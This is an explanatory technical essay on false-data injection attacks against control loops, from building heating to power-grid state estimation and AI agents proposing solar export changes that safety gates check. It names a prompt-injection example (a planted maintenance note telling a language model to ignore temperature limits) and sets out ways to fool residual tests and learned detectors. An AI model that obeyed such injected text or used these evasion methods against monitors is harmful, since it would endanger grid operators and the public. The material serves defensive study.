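# False-data injection against AI-driven control processes, and cross-checking against external data oracles

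## Control loops that act on reported data, and how outside sources can check it

In false-data injection, an attacker steers an automated system by giving it false reports about the world, without tampering with its controller. The controller follows its procedure correctly but takes the wrong action because the reports are false. These systems run a control loop, a process that repeatedly reads the state of something, decides what to do and acts. Power grids, traffic signals, trading programs and software agents built on language models all contain such loops. Each loop depends on reports, which here means any statements about the world that reach the controller from a sensor, a device, a person, a database or another program.

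Heating an office building is about the simplest case. Suppose a sensor in each room sends the temperature to a central controller every minute, and the controller opens the room's hot-water valve whenever the reading is below 21 °C. One room is already at 21 °C, but someone has tampered with its readings so that they are four degrees too low. The controller receives 17 °C, opens the valve and heats a warm room. When the room reaches 25 °C, the reading reaches 21 °C and the valve closes. From then on, the controller's log shows a room at its target temperature, because the unneeded heating has raised the false readings to the expected value. If the reading were stuck at 17 °C instead, the valve would never close.

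Cash, Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *On False Data Injection Attack against Building Automation Systems*, simulated the opposite case, a building that needs cooling on a July day in Florida, with a target of 22 °C. One attack added a fixed bias, such as 1 °C, to the room reading for twelve hours. The other replaced the reading with a constant just above the target, such as 22.005 °C, so the readings never showed any cooling. Both attacks made the fans, pump and chiller use more power.

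Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems*, give the idea an exact form. They divide a feedback system into the physical process, the sensors, the controller and the actuators (the valves or switches that carry out commands). Write $z_k$ for the true value at step $k$, $y_k$ for the reading that the controller receives, $K$ for the controller's procedure and $u_k$ for its command. In normal operation $y_k = z_k$ and $u_k = K(y_k)$. An attack on the sensor side gives

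$$y_k \neq z_k, \qquad u_k = K(y_k).$$

The second equation still holds, so an inspection of the controller finds nothing wrong. If an attacker took over the controller itself, that equation would break and an inspection could detect the attack. *Deriving Cyber-security Requirements for Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) likewise states that a "perfectly correct controller" issues harmful commands when its sensor data is spoofed, because the sensors are its only source of information about the physical world.

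*A Data-Driven Framework for Online Mitigation of False Data Injection Signals* (2025) counts altered commands as false-data injection, along with false reports. *Development of a hardware-In-the-Loop (HIL) testbed for cyber-physical security in smart buildings* (2022) also uses the term this way, for a building experiment in which the false input was a target temperature rather than a reading. The narrower sense, false reports only, is more useful here, but the experiment still shows how long a loop can take to recover. One hour of false input pushed the room from about 75 °F to 80 °F, and the building needed three more hours to return to normal.

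### False data, false instructions and false lessons

Two attacks on AI systems resemble false-data injection but call for different defences. Prompt injection puts instructions where a language model should find only data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text in an outside resource that the model will read. Training-data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker controls part of the data from which the model learns.

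Suppose a language model ran the heating. A maintenance note telling it to ignore the temperature limit and open every valve would be prompt injection. A doctored archive that had taught it to heat rooms at 25 °C would be poisoning. A false entry of 17 °C would be false-data injection. These attacks can be distinguished by what the controller would do if every report were true. Under false-data injection, it would act correctly. A poisoned model errs even on true readings, because the attack has altered $K$ itself, and an injected instruction can make the model depart from its designers' procedure whatever the temperature is. In practice the attacks can overlap, since one planted file may hold both a false fact and an instruction. But a filter that strips out instructions will leave the 17 °C in place, because it is an ordinary reading.

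Ordinary sensor faults also produce false data, and engineers have studied them for more than four decades. Urbina and colleagues build on that work but point out that its methods were meant for random failures and accidents. A majority vote among three sensors deals well with one that drifts, but it doesn't help against an attacker who controls two of them and makes them agree.

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) studies safety checks on AI agents in power distribution. It argues that a malicious change to a parameter looks the same in the evidence as an accidental one, so a check has to handle both.

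### The five places where data can be false

A temperature can go wrong at five places before the controller acts on it.

1. The surroundings of the sensor. *Sensor Attacks and Resilient Defense on HVAC Systems* (2023) gives the example of covering a room sensor with insulating material. The sensor then measures accurately, but it no longer measures the room.
2. The sensor or reporter. A compromised device can send any number at all, and so can a person, a vehicle or a software agent whose job is to report.
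3. The link. Cash and colleagues placed a relay between a real temperature sensor and a commercial building controller, and changed the readings on the way.
4. The stored record. Controllers also read tables, for instance of which sensor hangs in which room. Swap two entries and true readings will heat the wrong room. Xia's examples from power grids include wrong cable data and wrong device settings.
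5. The oracle, an outside source. If the controller starts the boiler early on the strength of a commercial weather forecast, whoever falsifies the forecast steers the boiler.

Most defences cover only some of these places. Cash and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise their own attack on the link from the timing of messages, which the relay disturbed. The better version identified every test segment correctly. However, it would miss insulation placed over the sensor, because that would not affect the timing.

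The oracle also has instruments, links and records of its own, so it is less of a single place than the list suggests. *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for blockchain-based business applications* (2022) describes two ways for it to fail. The data may be wrong at the source, or malfunction, tampering or collusion may corrupt good data on its way through.

### Oracles, and the difference between authentic and true data

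The term oracle, as used here, comes from blockchains. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement, and a smart contract is a program on that ledger that runs automatically when its conditions are met. Every computer must reach the same result, but if each looked up a price on the web separately, they would get different answers, as Collins explains in *Oracles*, a page of the developer documentation for the Ethereum blockchain. So an outside service, called an oracle, looks up the fact and writes it into the ledger, and all the computers read that one copy. In Collins's example, a smart contract that holds bets on a presidential election cannot pay out until an oracle supplies the winner.

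The contract will then execute on whatever the oracle has written, true or not. Blockchain developers call this the oracle problem, but *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) notes that digital systems in general may have no way to tell whether recorded sensor data reflects real events. More broadly, an oracle is any source outside the loop whose data the controller treats as fact or uses to check the reports it receives. Using an oracle for facts gives an attacker one more input to falsify, but using it as a check can force the attacker to falsify both the oracle's data and the reports, provided that the two don't share a source.

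Cryptography is very good at showing that data is authentic, meaning that it came from the stated sender and has not been altered since, but it can do little to show that the data matches the world. Some early oracle services attached cryptographic proofs to their data. Caldarelli (2025) observes in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* that such a proof can show that the data arrived unaltered but not that it was truthful. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a draft standard for digitally signed statements such as diplomas, likewise states that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein".

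In the heated building, a digital signature on each reading would stop the relay on the link, but it wouldn't help against the insulation or a compromised sensor, which would sign its false readings with a genuine key.

Price oracles often combine several sources, but this helps only if the sources are independent. *Two thousand years of the oracle problem* (2025) describes "freeloading", in which the computers of an oracle network copy one another's answers without checking them, so ten matching answers may be no better evidence than one. Caldarelli concludes that AI can improve an oracle by spotting anomalies or weighing sources, but cannot remove its dependence on unverifiable inputs. That seems right, since a model can only check reports against other reports.

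### Checking a report

The vocabulary for checks comes mostly from control engineering and from Xia's work on power grids. The heated building supplies the examples.

| Term | Meaning | In the heated building |
|---|---|---|
| State estimate | The controller's best reconstruction of the true situation from many reports | A temperature for every room, including rooms without a sensor |
| Residual test, or bad-data detection | A check that flags reports which fit badly with the state estimate | An alert when one room reads 17 °C and all its neighbours 21 °C |
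| Cross-check | A comparison of a report, or of the decision based on it, with data from another source | A caretaker takes a thermometer into the room |
| Provenance | The record of which instruments, channels and databases a piece of data depends on | This sensor, this network, this table of room labels |
| Independent source | A source that shares no corruptible instrument, channel or record with the report it checks | The caretaker's thermometer |
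| Shared-source failure | A check that passes a false report because both depend on the same corrupted data | An overheating alarm wired to the falsified sensor |
| Gate | A check outside the controller that must approve an action before it goes ahead | A separate program that approves or refuses each valve command |

*BIoTA Control-Aware Attack Analytics for Building Internet of Things* (2021) cites a real counterpart to the overheating alarm, a physical attack on an infant incubator's temperature sensor. The attack also kept the automatic temperature alarm from going off, presumably because the alarm relied on the same sensor.

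How useful a second source is depends on where the data is falsified. A second sensor on the same network will reveal that the first has been covered with insulation, but not that an attacker who controls the network has changed both readings. The second source must also measure something close enough to the value being checked. An outdoor weather station is independent of the room sensor, but it can't show whether the room is at 17 °C or 21 °C.

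Physical law can serve as a check too. Urbina and colleagues give the example of a water tank whose level should rise when the intake valve opens. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the controller, the valve or the sensor. In the heated room, this check catches the reading stuck at 17 °C, because an hour of heating should have changed it. It may well miss the four-degree offset, since those readings rise as they should.

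### False acceptance and false rejection

A gate can approve an unsafe action, which is false acceptance, or refuse a safe one, which is false rejection. Each error has its own rate:

$$\text{false acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{unsafe actions approved}}{\text{all unsafe actions}}, \qquad \text{false rejection rate} = \frac{\text{safe actions refused}}{\text{all safe actions}}.$$

Either rate is easy to reduce to zero if the other is ignored. A gate that refuses every action never accepts an unsafe one, but it is useless because it also refuses every safe one. In a milder case from Xia's simulations, a gate with a wide safety margin refused nearly all the safe requests that would bring a power line close to its voltage limit.

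When attacks are rare, most of the actions a gate refuses can be safe. If 100 of 100,000 actions are unsafe, a gate with a false acceptance rate of 1% and a false rejection rate of 2% stops 99 of the unsafe actions but also refuses 1,998 safe ones. About 95% of its refusals are then mistakes, and the people who have to deal with them will soon be tempted to approve everything.

A gate can also do harm by refusing a legitimate action. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, warns that false alarms from AI can cause needless downtime and distract operators into further errors. A gate that wrongly blocks the heating in a hard frost can cause the pipes to burst. An attacker could cause this deliberately by falsifying the source that the gate consults.

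Counting missed attacks can also mislead, because an attacker who knows the alarm threshold can stay just below it. Urbina and colleagues therefore propose weighing false alarms against the damage an undetected attack can do. Checks can also be too slow for the process they protect. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a protective relay in a power grid that works on a 4-millisecond cycle, which is too short for an authentication method that needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal.

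### Where AI models sit in these loops

CISA and its partners map AI uses onto a standard hierarchy of industrial systems, which runs from sensors and valves at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3. Some local controllers run small ones to detect anomalies or balance loads, and site-wide systems may use them to recommend actions to operators. Language models are typically used at the business levels, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

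AI agents, which split a goal into steps, use software tools and adapt to the results, have mostly not been used on live equipment either. *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Engineering* (Ghosh and Mittal, 2025) presents four case studies, all of them office work: power-system studies, substation lighting, bills of quantities and pricing for battery-swapping stations.

That distance is shrinking. Xia describes agents moving from analysis toward operational recommendations, usually with the agent proposing, conventional software computing and a fixed gate deciding. The US Energy Department's Genesis Mission funds AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). A $60 million partnership between Microsoft and the department goes further by using AI to automate nuclear reactor control (Larson, 2026, *Microsoft's $60 Million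 Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*).

An agent's loop, which Hatami and colleagues describe as observe, reason, act, has the same structure as the heating controller's. But an agent acts on a wider variety of reports, including retrieved documents, the outputs of software tools and messages from other agents, and an attacker can forge any of these.

Much of the theory of false-data injection comes from control loops with no AI model. According to *A Language for Modelling False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things* (2021), the term was first used for sensor networks and later for power grids. In a power grid, false sensor data leads to a wrong estimate of the state of the whole network.

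## Power grids: false meter readings that agree with one another

A grid operator cannot directly measure everything that matters, so the programs in the control centre work from a state estimate based on meter readings. Contingency analysis predicts what would happen if a line or a generator failed, and economic dispatch calculates how much each power plant should produce. None of this needs an AI model, and control-room staff usually take part in the decisions. *Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2014) describes a typical system as having around 10,000 state variables and producing a new estimate every few minutes.

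### Least squares and the residual test

In the simplest model, the state $x$ is a list of $n$ voltage angles, one for each bus except a reference bus, whose angle is zero by convention. (A bus is a point where lines, generators and customers connect.) The power on a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends. The $m$ meter readings $z$ therefore depend on the state through a matrix $H$, plus random meter errors $e$:

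$$z = Hx + e.$$

The layout of the network, the electrical properties of its lines and the positions of the meters determine $H$. Engineers call this the DC model, although it is a linear approximation of an alternating-current grid.

There are more meters than unknowns, and because of the errors no state fits every reading exactly. Least squares picks the estimate $\hat{x}$ with the smallest weighted sum of squared mismatches:

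$$\hat{x} = (H^T W H)^{-1} H^T W z.$$

Here $W$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $1/\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i$ is the typical error of meter $i$, so accurate meters count for more. The residual, $r = z - H\hat{x}$, is the mismatch that remains. The residual test raises an alarm if the residual is longer than a threshold. When the meter errors follow a normal distribution, the weighted squared length $J = r^T W r$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $m - n$ degrees of freedom, so the operator can set the threshold to give a chosen rate of false alarms, such as 5%.

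In a simple triangular grid, three identical lines join three buses, and each line has a meter. One bus is the reference. In suitable units, the meters read $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. If the true state is (1.0, 0.6) and the meters are perfect and equally weighted, they read (1.0, 0.6, 0.4). An attacker then changes the second reading to 0.8. The first two readings imply that the third should be 0.2, but it is still 0.4. Least squares spreads the disagreement over all three meters. The estimate becomes (1.067, 0.733) and the residual (−0.067, 0.067, 0.067), which has a length of about 0.115. A threshold of 0.1 would catch the attack, but the operator still couldn't tell which meter was false, because the three mismatches are equally large.

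If the attacker also changes the third reading to 0.2, the readings are (1.0, 0.8, 0.2). They fit the state (1.0, 0.8) exactly, so the residual is zero.

### Why consistent false data passes

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that every grid in the linear model has this weakness. Suppose that the attacker adds $a = Hc$ to the readings, where $c$ is any list of $n$ numbers. Then the new estimate and the new residual are

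$$\hat{x}_{\text{bad}} = (H^T W H)^{-1} H^T W (z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c,$$

$$z + Hc - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}.$$

The estimate shifts by exactly $c$, while the residual does not change. Any test that uses only the residual therefore gives the same result as it would on the true readings, however large $c$ is. In the triangle, $c$ is (0, 0.2) and $a$ is (0, 0.2, −0.2).

Power engineers knew that several bad readings can mask one another, and had methods for finding them. But as Liu and colleagues point out, those methods also assume that bad readings usually leave large residuals. That assumption is reasonable for broken meters, but an attacker can choose false values that satisfy the physics of the grid. The residual test only checks the meters against one another, so, like a majority vote among sensors, it fails when the false readings agree.

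### How many meters the attacker needs

The attacker can't change every reading, so $a$ has to be zero at each meter out of reach. Liu and colleagues proved that control of any $m - n + 1$ meters is always enough. That is two of the three in the triangle, and 824 in a standard test grid with 300 buses, 1,122 readings and 299 unknown angles. A well-placed attacker needs far fewer, because a bus usually connects to only a few others, so most entries of $H$ are zero.

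The paper tested this in simulation on five standard grids with 9 to 300 buses. In some experiments the attacker had access to a random set of meters, and in others the attacker could choose which ones.

| What the attacker has and wants | 118-bus grid (490 readings) | 300-bus grid (1,122 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| A random 30% of meters; any false estimate | Succeeds about 10% of the time | Succeeds about 60% of the time |
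| Chosen meters; any false estimate | 4 meters | 4 meters |
| Chosen meters; a set error in one angle | At most 22 meters | At most 27 meters |
| Chosen meters; a set error in one angle and no change in the others | Fewer than 35 meters | Fewer than 40 meters |
| Chosen meters; set errors in ten angles | 60–130 meters | 55–140 meters |

The figure of four comes from buses connected to the grid by a single line. Shifting the angle at such a bus affects only the power readings at that bus and its neighbour, and the flow readings at the two ends of the line. Finding the right meters for one angle in the 300-bus grid took less than 2.6 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer of the time.

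The hardest task was to change one angle without changing any others, using randomly assigned meters. Even with 700 of the 1,122 readings, the attacker could do this for only 13 to 16 of the 299 angles. The threat therefore depends heavily on which meters an attacker can reach. The four-meter attack also falsifies only an angle at the edge of the network, which may not lead the operator to do anything harmful.

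### Objections about knowledge and nonlinearity

In the longer journal version, which has the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) note several obstacles to the attack. The attacker must know the current layout of the grid, which maintenance and equipment failures change often, and normally only the control centre has the up-to-date version. Many of the meters are in guarded substations, and experienced operators may notice something odd. The DC model also becomes inaccurate for large grids, so an attack designed with it may have limited effect.

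Later work has weakened the objection that an attacker would need to know $H$. Kim and colleagues showed that it is enough to know which combinations of readings the grid can produce, and that an attacker who watches the readings for long enough can estimate this from how they vary together. Under some conditions, watching only some of the meters is enough. The attacks still performed well in simulations of 14-bus and 118-bus grids that used the full nonlinear equations.

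The same paper describes a data framing attack, in which the attacker sets off the alarm on purpose. Control-centre software commonly responds to an alarm by discarding the reading with the largest normalised mismatch and estimating again. The attacker arranges the false data so that the software discards true readings and keeps false ones. The remaining data then looks consistent, though the estimate can be very wrong.

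*A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (Teixeira, Dán and colleagues, 2010) tested attacks designed with the linear model on actual control-centre software, using an example network of 27 buses and 40 lines. The software estimated the state with nonlinear equations, but very large false values still passed undetected. However, *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack* (Liang, Sankar and Kosut, 2015) points out that a linear attack becomes detectable on a nonlinear estimator when $c$ is too large. In the paper's own attack, the attacker avoids this by running a small nonlinear state estimate for the part of the grid under attack.

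*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) explains geometrically why the residual test can miss false readings even when the grid model is nonlinear. Apart from noise, the sets of readings that a real grid could produce form a surface in the space of possible readings, flat in the DC model and curved in a nonlinear one. The residual measures the distance from that surface, so an attacker who moves the readings along it leaves the residual unchanged. Xiao and Weng reconstruct the surface from past readings and the general form of the power-flow equations, without the layout or line data of the particular grid. An ordinary neural network trained to compress and restore readings isn't guaranteed to recover the surface. Even if it reproduces every true reading perfectly, its output may land far off the surface once the attacker shifts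 its internal representation.

Together, these papers make a strong case that an attacker can deceive the estimator without inside knowledge, but they provide much less evidence on whether the deception would do any damage.

### What harm false estimates can do

A false estimate does physical harm only if it changes what the operator does. In the triangle, the line between the two non-reference buses carries 0.4, but the operator sees 0.2. If the line's limit is 0.45, the dispatch software calculates a margin of 0.25, when the true margin is 0.05. It may then send more power down the line and overload it.

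Liang and colleagues simulated this on a 24-bus grid. The attacker made demand appear to move between places without changing the total, so that dispatch would push as much power as possible through a chosen line. At the grid's normal ratings, the attack never caused an overload, even when the attacker controlled every meter. The researchers then halved all the line ratings to represent a congested grid. In a nonlinear simulation of this case, the attack overloaded the target line and three others while shifting apparent demand at each bus by at most 30%.

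Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, are more sceptical. Large grids generally follow the N-1 rule: the loss of any single line or generator must not overload the rest. Dispatch software that enforces the rule keeps a margin on the lines, and earlier attack studies often left this out. On a synthetic 2,000-bus model of the Texas grid, an attack designed with the older, simpler dispatch model was supposed to overload the busiest transformer, but the transformer's load stayed at about 77% of its rating.

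Chu and colleagues next gave the attacker complete knowledge of the dispatch software. They found no overload in normal operation, even when they let apparent demand shift by 90%. The attack could overload 8 of 25 target lines and transformers, but only if another specific line or transformer had failed, and most of the overloads were under 10%. One of these attacks required control of the readings at more than 800 buses. They also note that an attacker who can cut lines at will could cut several of them and would not need false data.

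This is the best argument against treating the attack as a likely cause of blackouts, but the attack can still do harm. In one simulation, it used up the grid's safety margin without anyone knowing. The operator's screen showed a grid that would survive any single outage, but one of those outages would have loaded a line to 112% of its emergency limit. The results for the congested 24-bus grid suggest that the danger is greatest when the margin is already thin. Both studies are simulations, and neither shows how often real grids run with such a thin margin.

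False data can also move prices. In many electricity markets each bus has its own price, which rises when congested lines keep cheap power from reaching it. *Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid* (Mohammad, 2018) gives an example in which power initially costs \$15 per megawatt-hour at every bus. False readings make one line look congested, so the market software calls on a generator priced at \$30 per megawatt-hour, and the price at one bus rises to \$32.88. A trader who knew this in advance could buy at a cheaper bus and sell at the expensive one. The example is weak evidence of what would happen in a real market, because it has only five buses and three generators, and the price simulation imitated the false readings by changing the demand figures by hand.

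There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker using consistent false readings to pass the residual test of a working grid. In the Ukrainian blackout of December 2015, the best-known cyberattack on a grid, the intruders opened circuit breakers by remote control, which did not require deceiving a state estimator. *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (Reda, Anwar and Mahmood, 2021) gives a figure of 283 for the energy sector in 2019, described as cyberattack incidents in the text but as vulnerabilities in the accompanying chart. Either way, the figure doesn't show that any of them involved false meter readings.

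The simulations suggest checking the grid's apparent state against outside data. To mislead dispatch, the attacker has to make demand appear where there is none, so a demand forecast or data from independent household meters could contradict the false state even when all the grid's own meter readings are consistent with it. Both overload studies limit the apparent shift in demand for this reason. In the uncongested 24-bus grid, a 20% limit kept the attacker from changing the flow on any target line by more than 1%.

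### Protecting a well-chosen set of meters

The operator can also secure some of the meters, for instance with encryption and physical guards. Kim and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that an undetectable attack is possible if and only if the meters outside the attacker's control are too few, or too badly placed, to determine the state by themselves. The operator should therefore protect a set of meters that does determine the state, so that any false state would conflict with at least one protected reading.

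In the triangle, protecting any two meters is enough. A grid with $n$ unknowns needs at least $n$ protected meters, or 299 of the 1,122 meters (about 27%) in the 300-bus grid. The choice of meters also matters, because protecting 299 meters crowded into one region would leave the rest of the grid exposed.

Partial protection still makes attacks harder. Teixeira and colleagues give each reading a security score, which is the smallest number of readings an attacker would have to change to falsify that one undetected. Securing a few meters or adding new ones can raise the lowest scores.

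The theorem depends on the protected readings being true, which encryption alone can't guarantee. It also assumes $H$ is correct, but the control centre builds $H$ from stored records of the network, so a false record of whether a switch is open or closed can lead to a false state estimate even when the readings are true. If a protected meter breaks down, the remaining ones may no longer be enough. Even if they all work, an attacker can still introduce small errors that are hard to tell from meter noise.

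### Replayed readings and secret signals

The residual test checks one set of readings at a time, so it also passes old readings that were true when the meters took them. An attacker can replay them without a model of the grid. In a famous case from a different industry, Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant by changing their rotation speed while feeding the monitoring system recordings of normal operation. Stuxnet had also taken over the controllers, so this was more than false-data injection, but the replay hid the damage from the operators.

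One answer is to add a small random signal to the control commands and check that the readings respond to it. Control engineers call this a watermark. Suppose that a reading $y_k$ changes from one step to the next according to

$$y_{k+1} = \phi y_k + \beta u_k + w_k, \qquad u_k = K(y_k) + d_k,$$

where $\phi$ and $\beta$ are known constants, $w_k$ is noise, $K$ is the controller's normal procedure and $d_k$ is the secret signal. A monitor predicts each reading from the previous reading and the command. With live data, the prediction is wrong only by the noise $w_k$. Now suppose that an attacker replays data from $T$ steps ago. The old readings contain the response to the old signal, but the monitor expects the response to the new one. The error becomes

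$$w_{k-T} + \beta(d_{k-T} - d_k),$$

and its variance rises from $\sigma_w^2$ to $\sigma_w^2 + 2\beta^2\sigma_d^2$. Without the secret signal, the second term would vanish and the replay would look perfectly normal.

If the watermark moves the readings by half as much as the noise does, the variance of the error rises by 50%. The monitor can't detect that from a single reading, so it has to collect evidence over time. Urbina and colleagues found that tests that keep a running record of past errors generally do better than tests that judge each error alone.

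A watermark constantly disturbs the process, and a stronger one detects attacks faster but worsens control. It doesn't help detect a false offset added to live readings, because the readings still respond to the signal as expected. An attacker who can read the commands and has a good model of the process can also calculate the response that the monitor expects. Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025) note in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* that the guarantees of one leading watermark test assume normally distributed noise and a specific kind of attack.

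### Changing the lines

In a moving-target defence, the operator alters the electrical properties of some lines, or switches lines in and out, so that the attacker's knowledge of $H$ goes out of date. Suppose the operator changes the third line of the triangle so that its meter reads $1.25(x_1 - x_2)$. If the state remains (1.0, 0.6), the true readings are (1.0, 0.6, 0.5). An attacker who still adds (0, 0.2, −0.2) produces (1.0, 0.8, 0.3), but a state of (1.0, 0.8) would give a third reading of 0.25, so the residual is no longer zero.

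However, it is only about 0.025 long, roughly a fifth of what the one-meter attack produced, and ordinary meter noise could easily hide it. A larger change to the line would make it easier to distinguish from noise but would also move power flows further from the cheapest arrangement.

Some attacks stay hidden even after the operator alters the lines. If the attacker adds 0.2 to each of the first two readings and leaves the third alone, both angles appear to rise by the same amount. Their difference is unchanged, so the false readings fit the altered triangle as well as they fitted the original. Teixeira and colleagues proved a more general result for the angle part of the model. Under certain assumptions, an attack stays hidden after line properties change, as long as the change doesn't affect the flow readings the attacker is falsifying. The operator therefore has to alter lines in many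 parts of the grid. The operator must also make these changes faster than an attacker can learn the new $H$ from observed readings, as the method of Kim and colleagues does.

### What learned detectors achieve

An attack of the form $a = Hc$ passes the residual test but may still produce a combination of readings that is unusual for the grid. Detectors trained on examples can detect such combinations, often with near-perfect scores. They do much worse against an attacker who trains a neural network on past readings to generate a complete false set.

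Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation*, trained five detectors on older attacks in a 14-bus grid. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Four of the five scored at least 0.989 on the older attacks and zero on the generated readings. The residual test detected none of the generated readings either. Yet these attacks caused a median error of about 16% in the estimated flow on the worst-affected line.

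The generated readings are too clean, because a network trained to minimise squared error learns the average reading for given conditions and tends to leave out random meter noise. In the 14-bus grid, the squared residual $J$ is normally around 41, and the residual test raises an alarm above 56.9. For generated readings, $J$ was around 8. Operators had no reason to check for low values, because faulty meters push $J$ up.

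The remedy is to raise an alarm when $J$ is either too high or too low. This two-sided test needs no examples of attacks. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) reports that it caught up to 99% of three kinds of generated attack, while the ordinary one-sided test caught at most 5% at a similar false-alarm rate.

It also works when the network changes, which matters if the operator alters the grid to confuse attackers (a moving-target defence). A detector trained on raw readings from one layout of the 14-bus grid scored 0.750 on that layout and zero on others, so such a defence could disable the operator's own detector. A rule based on $J$ scored above 0.98 on average across layouts in each of four test grids. It performed worse when the errors of different meters were correlated, with a version calibrated only on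 normal data falling from about 0.96 to 0.64.

Das and colleagues instead compare each reading with what recent readings predict, a method for control systems in general. Their detector requires no assumption about the attacker's strategy. They prove a limit on its false alarms when the attacker strikes intermittently, and a limit on its missed attacks when the injected error is large enough.

The two-sided test got its near-perfect scores against attackers who didn't try to evade it, and both 2026 papers on generated readings leave out adaptive attackers. Adding artificial noise of the right size to the generated readings would bring $J$ back to its normal range, which doesn't look difficult for an attacker who knows roughly how accurate the meters are. The two-sided test also doesn't help against the original attack from 2009. That attack adds $Hc$ to live readings, which keeps their real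 noise, so $J$ is exactly what it would have been without the attack.

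## Solar export limits: an AI agent and its safety check reading the same false data

Engineers designed local power lines to carry electricity from a substation to customers. On a sunny midday, surplus solar power flows the other way and raises the voltage, usually most at the far end of a long line. Network operators therefore cap how much power each site may export. *Prosumer-Driven Optimisation of Dynamic Operating Envelopes* (Nimalsiri, Mahdavi and Ratnam, 2026) reports that some Australian operators now vary the caps with network conditions. Energex in Queensland recalculates them every 5 minutes and SA Power Networks every 15. Each site's inverter, which converts the panels' output to alternating current, keeps exports within the latest cap and reports the actual amount, which the operator can use to refine later caps. According to Endeavour Energy's *Flexible exports*, variable caps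 are the default for eligible new and upgraded systems on its network in New South Wales from November 2026.

This control loop depends partly on devices that the operator doesn't own. An inverter that loses contact falls back to a low fixed cap, such as 1.5 kW per phase, but this doesn't help if the inverter stays connected and sends false data. The security company Forescout found 46 new vulnerabilities in products from three of the world's largest inverter makers, Sungrow, Growatt and SMA.

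The Australian operators set their caps with conventional software. Xia simulates a further step, in which an AI agent proposes raising the caps and a gate tests each proposal. Most utilities are not close to using AI this way. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that they use it for tasks such as forecasting demand and deciding which equipment to maintain first. One expert told Wilden that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

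### Earlier gates and the data they trust

In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) tested an earlier gate. The agent has no direct access to equipment and can only propose commands from a short list, such as changing a generator's output or opening a line. The gate simulates each command on the grid's current estimated state. It releases the command only if the simulated network stays connected and within the limits on lines, generators and cuts in supply. Otherwise, the gate blocks the command, and a human operator receives a list of the limits it would have broken.

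The test used a 14-bus grid and a random proposal generator instead of a language model. In 500 trials that imitated prompt injection, the generator proposed 421 unsafe actions. A command-format check released all 421, a filter for suspicious phrases released 210, and the gate released none. But Rafy points out that the gate used the same grid model, state and limits that determined which actions counted as unsafe, so the result shows only that the program follows its own rule.

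A second experiment gave the gate wrong inputs. When the true load at each bus differed from the gate's figure by up to 20%, the gate approved 5.63% of unsafe actions. When the true line ratings were 20% lower than those in the model, it approved 30.09%. The load errors led to fewer unsafe approvals because they were random and could partly cancel out. An attacker would choose errors that all push the decision in the same direction, so the 5.63% rate is a poor guide to the effect of false-data injection.

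Checks against physics work well when the measurements are true. In *GridAnchor*, Bahi and Masrur (2026) simulated a chain of three AI agents that forecast demand, estimated voltages and controlled solar plants and batteries. They inserted errors into the agents' messages, such as a number in the wrong units. Their verifier compared the messages with the measurements and a model of the grid, and kept every voltage within limits on all 16 test days. A conventional bad-data test with the same repair procedure did nearly as well. However, Bahi and Masrur treat false-data injection as a separate problem because it corrupts the measurements.

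Human approval may not solve that problem either. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) proposes a control-room assistant that needs an operator's consent for any action with side effects. The grid model calculates the figures the operator sees, so the language model can't invent them, but false measurements would still reach the operator through the grid model. Many agents have less protection. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) found that most earlier systems had no separate verification step.

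### A test grid with a hidden true state

Xia added 26 solar systems, with a total capacity of 8.13 MW, to a standard 123-bus test feeder (a local network supplied from one substation). Voltages had to stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times their nominal value. Each case was a request for more export from two to five solar systems in one area, which were producing at most 20% of the power available to them.

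There were 1,654 requests, some with true data and others with an attack or an error in the operator's records. Xia chose their sizes so that the highest true voltage afterwards was equally likely to be just below the limit, at 1.04 to 1.0495, or just above it, at 1.0505 to 1.065. The test is demanding because even a small error in the estimate can reverse the decision.

Unlike Rafy's first experiment, this one kept the true grid separate from the gate's model. One simulation represented the true grid, and a hidden evaluator used it to decide whether each request was safe. The operator had a second model, built from records of the network and supplied with three kinds of data:

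- measurements from the utility's own sensors at the substation, the voltage regulators and four switches;
- output and voltage reports from every solar system, which arrive through the vendors' cloud services;
- demand forecasts, with a typical error of 30%.

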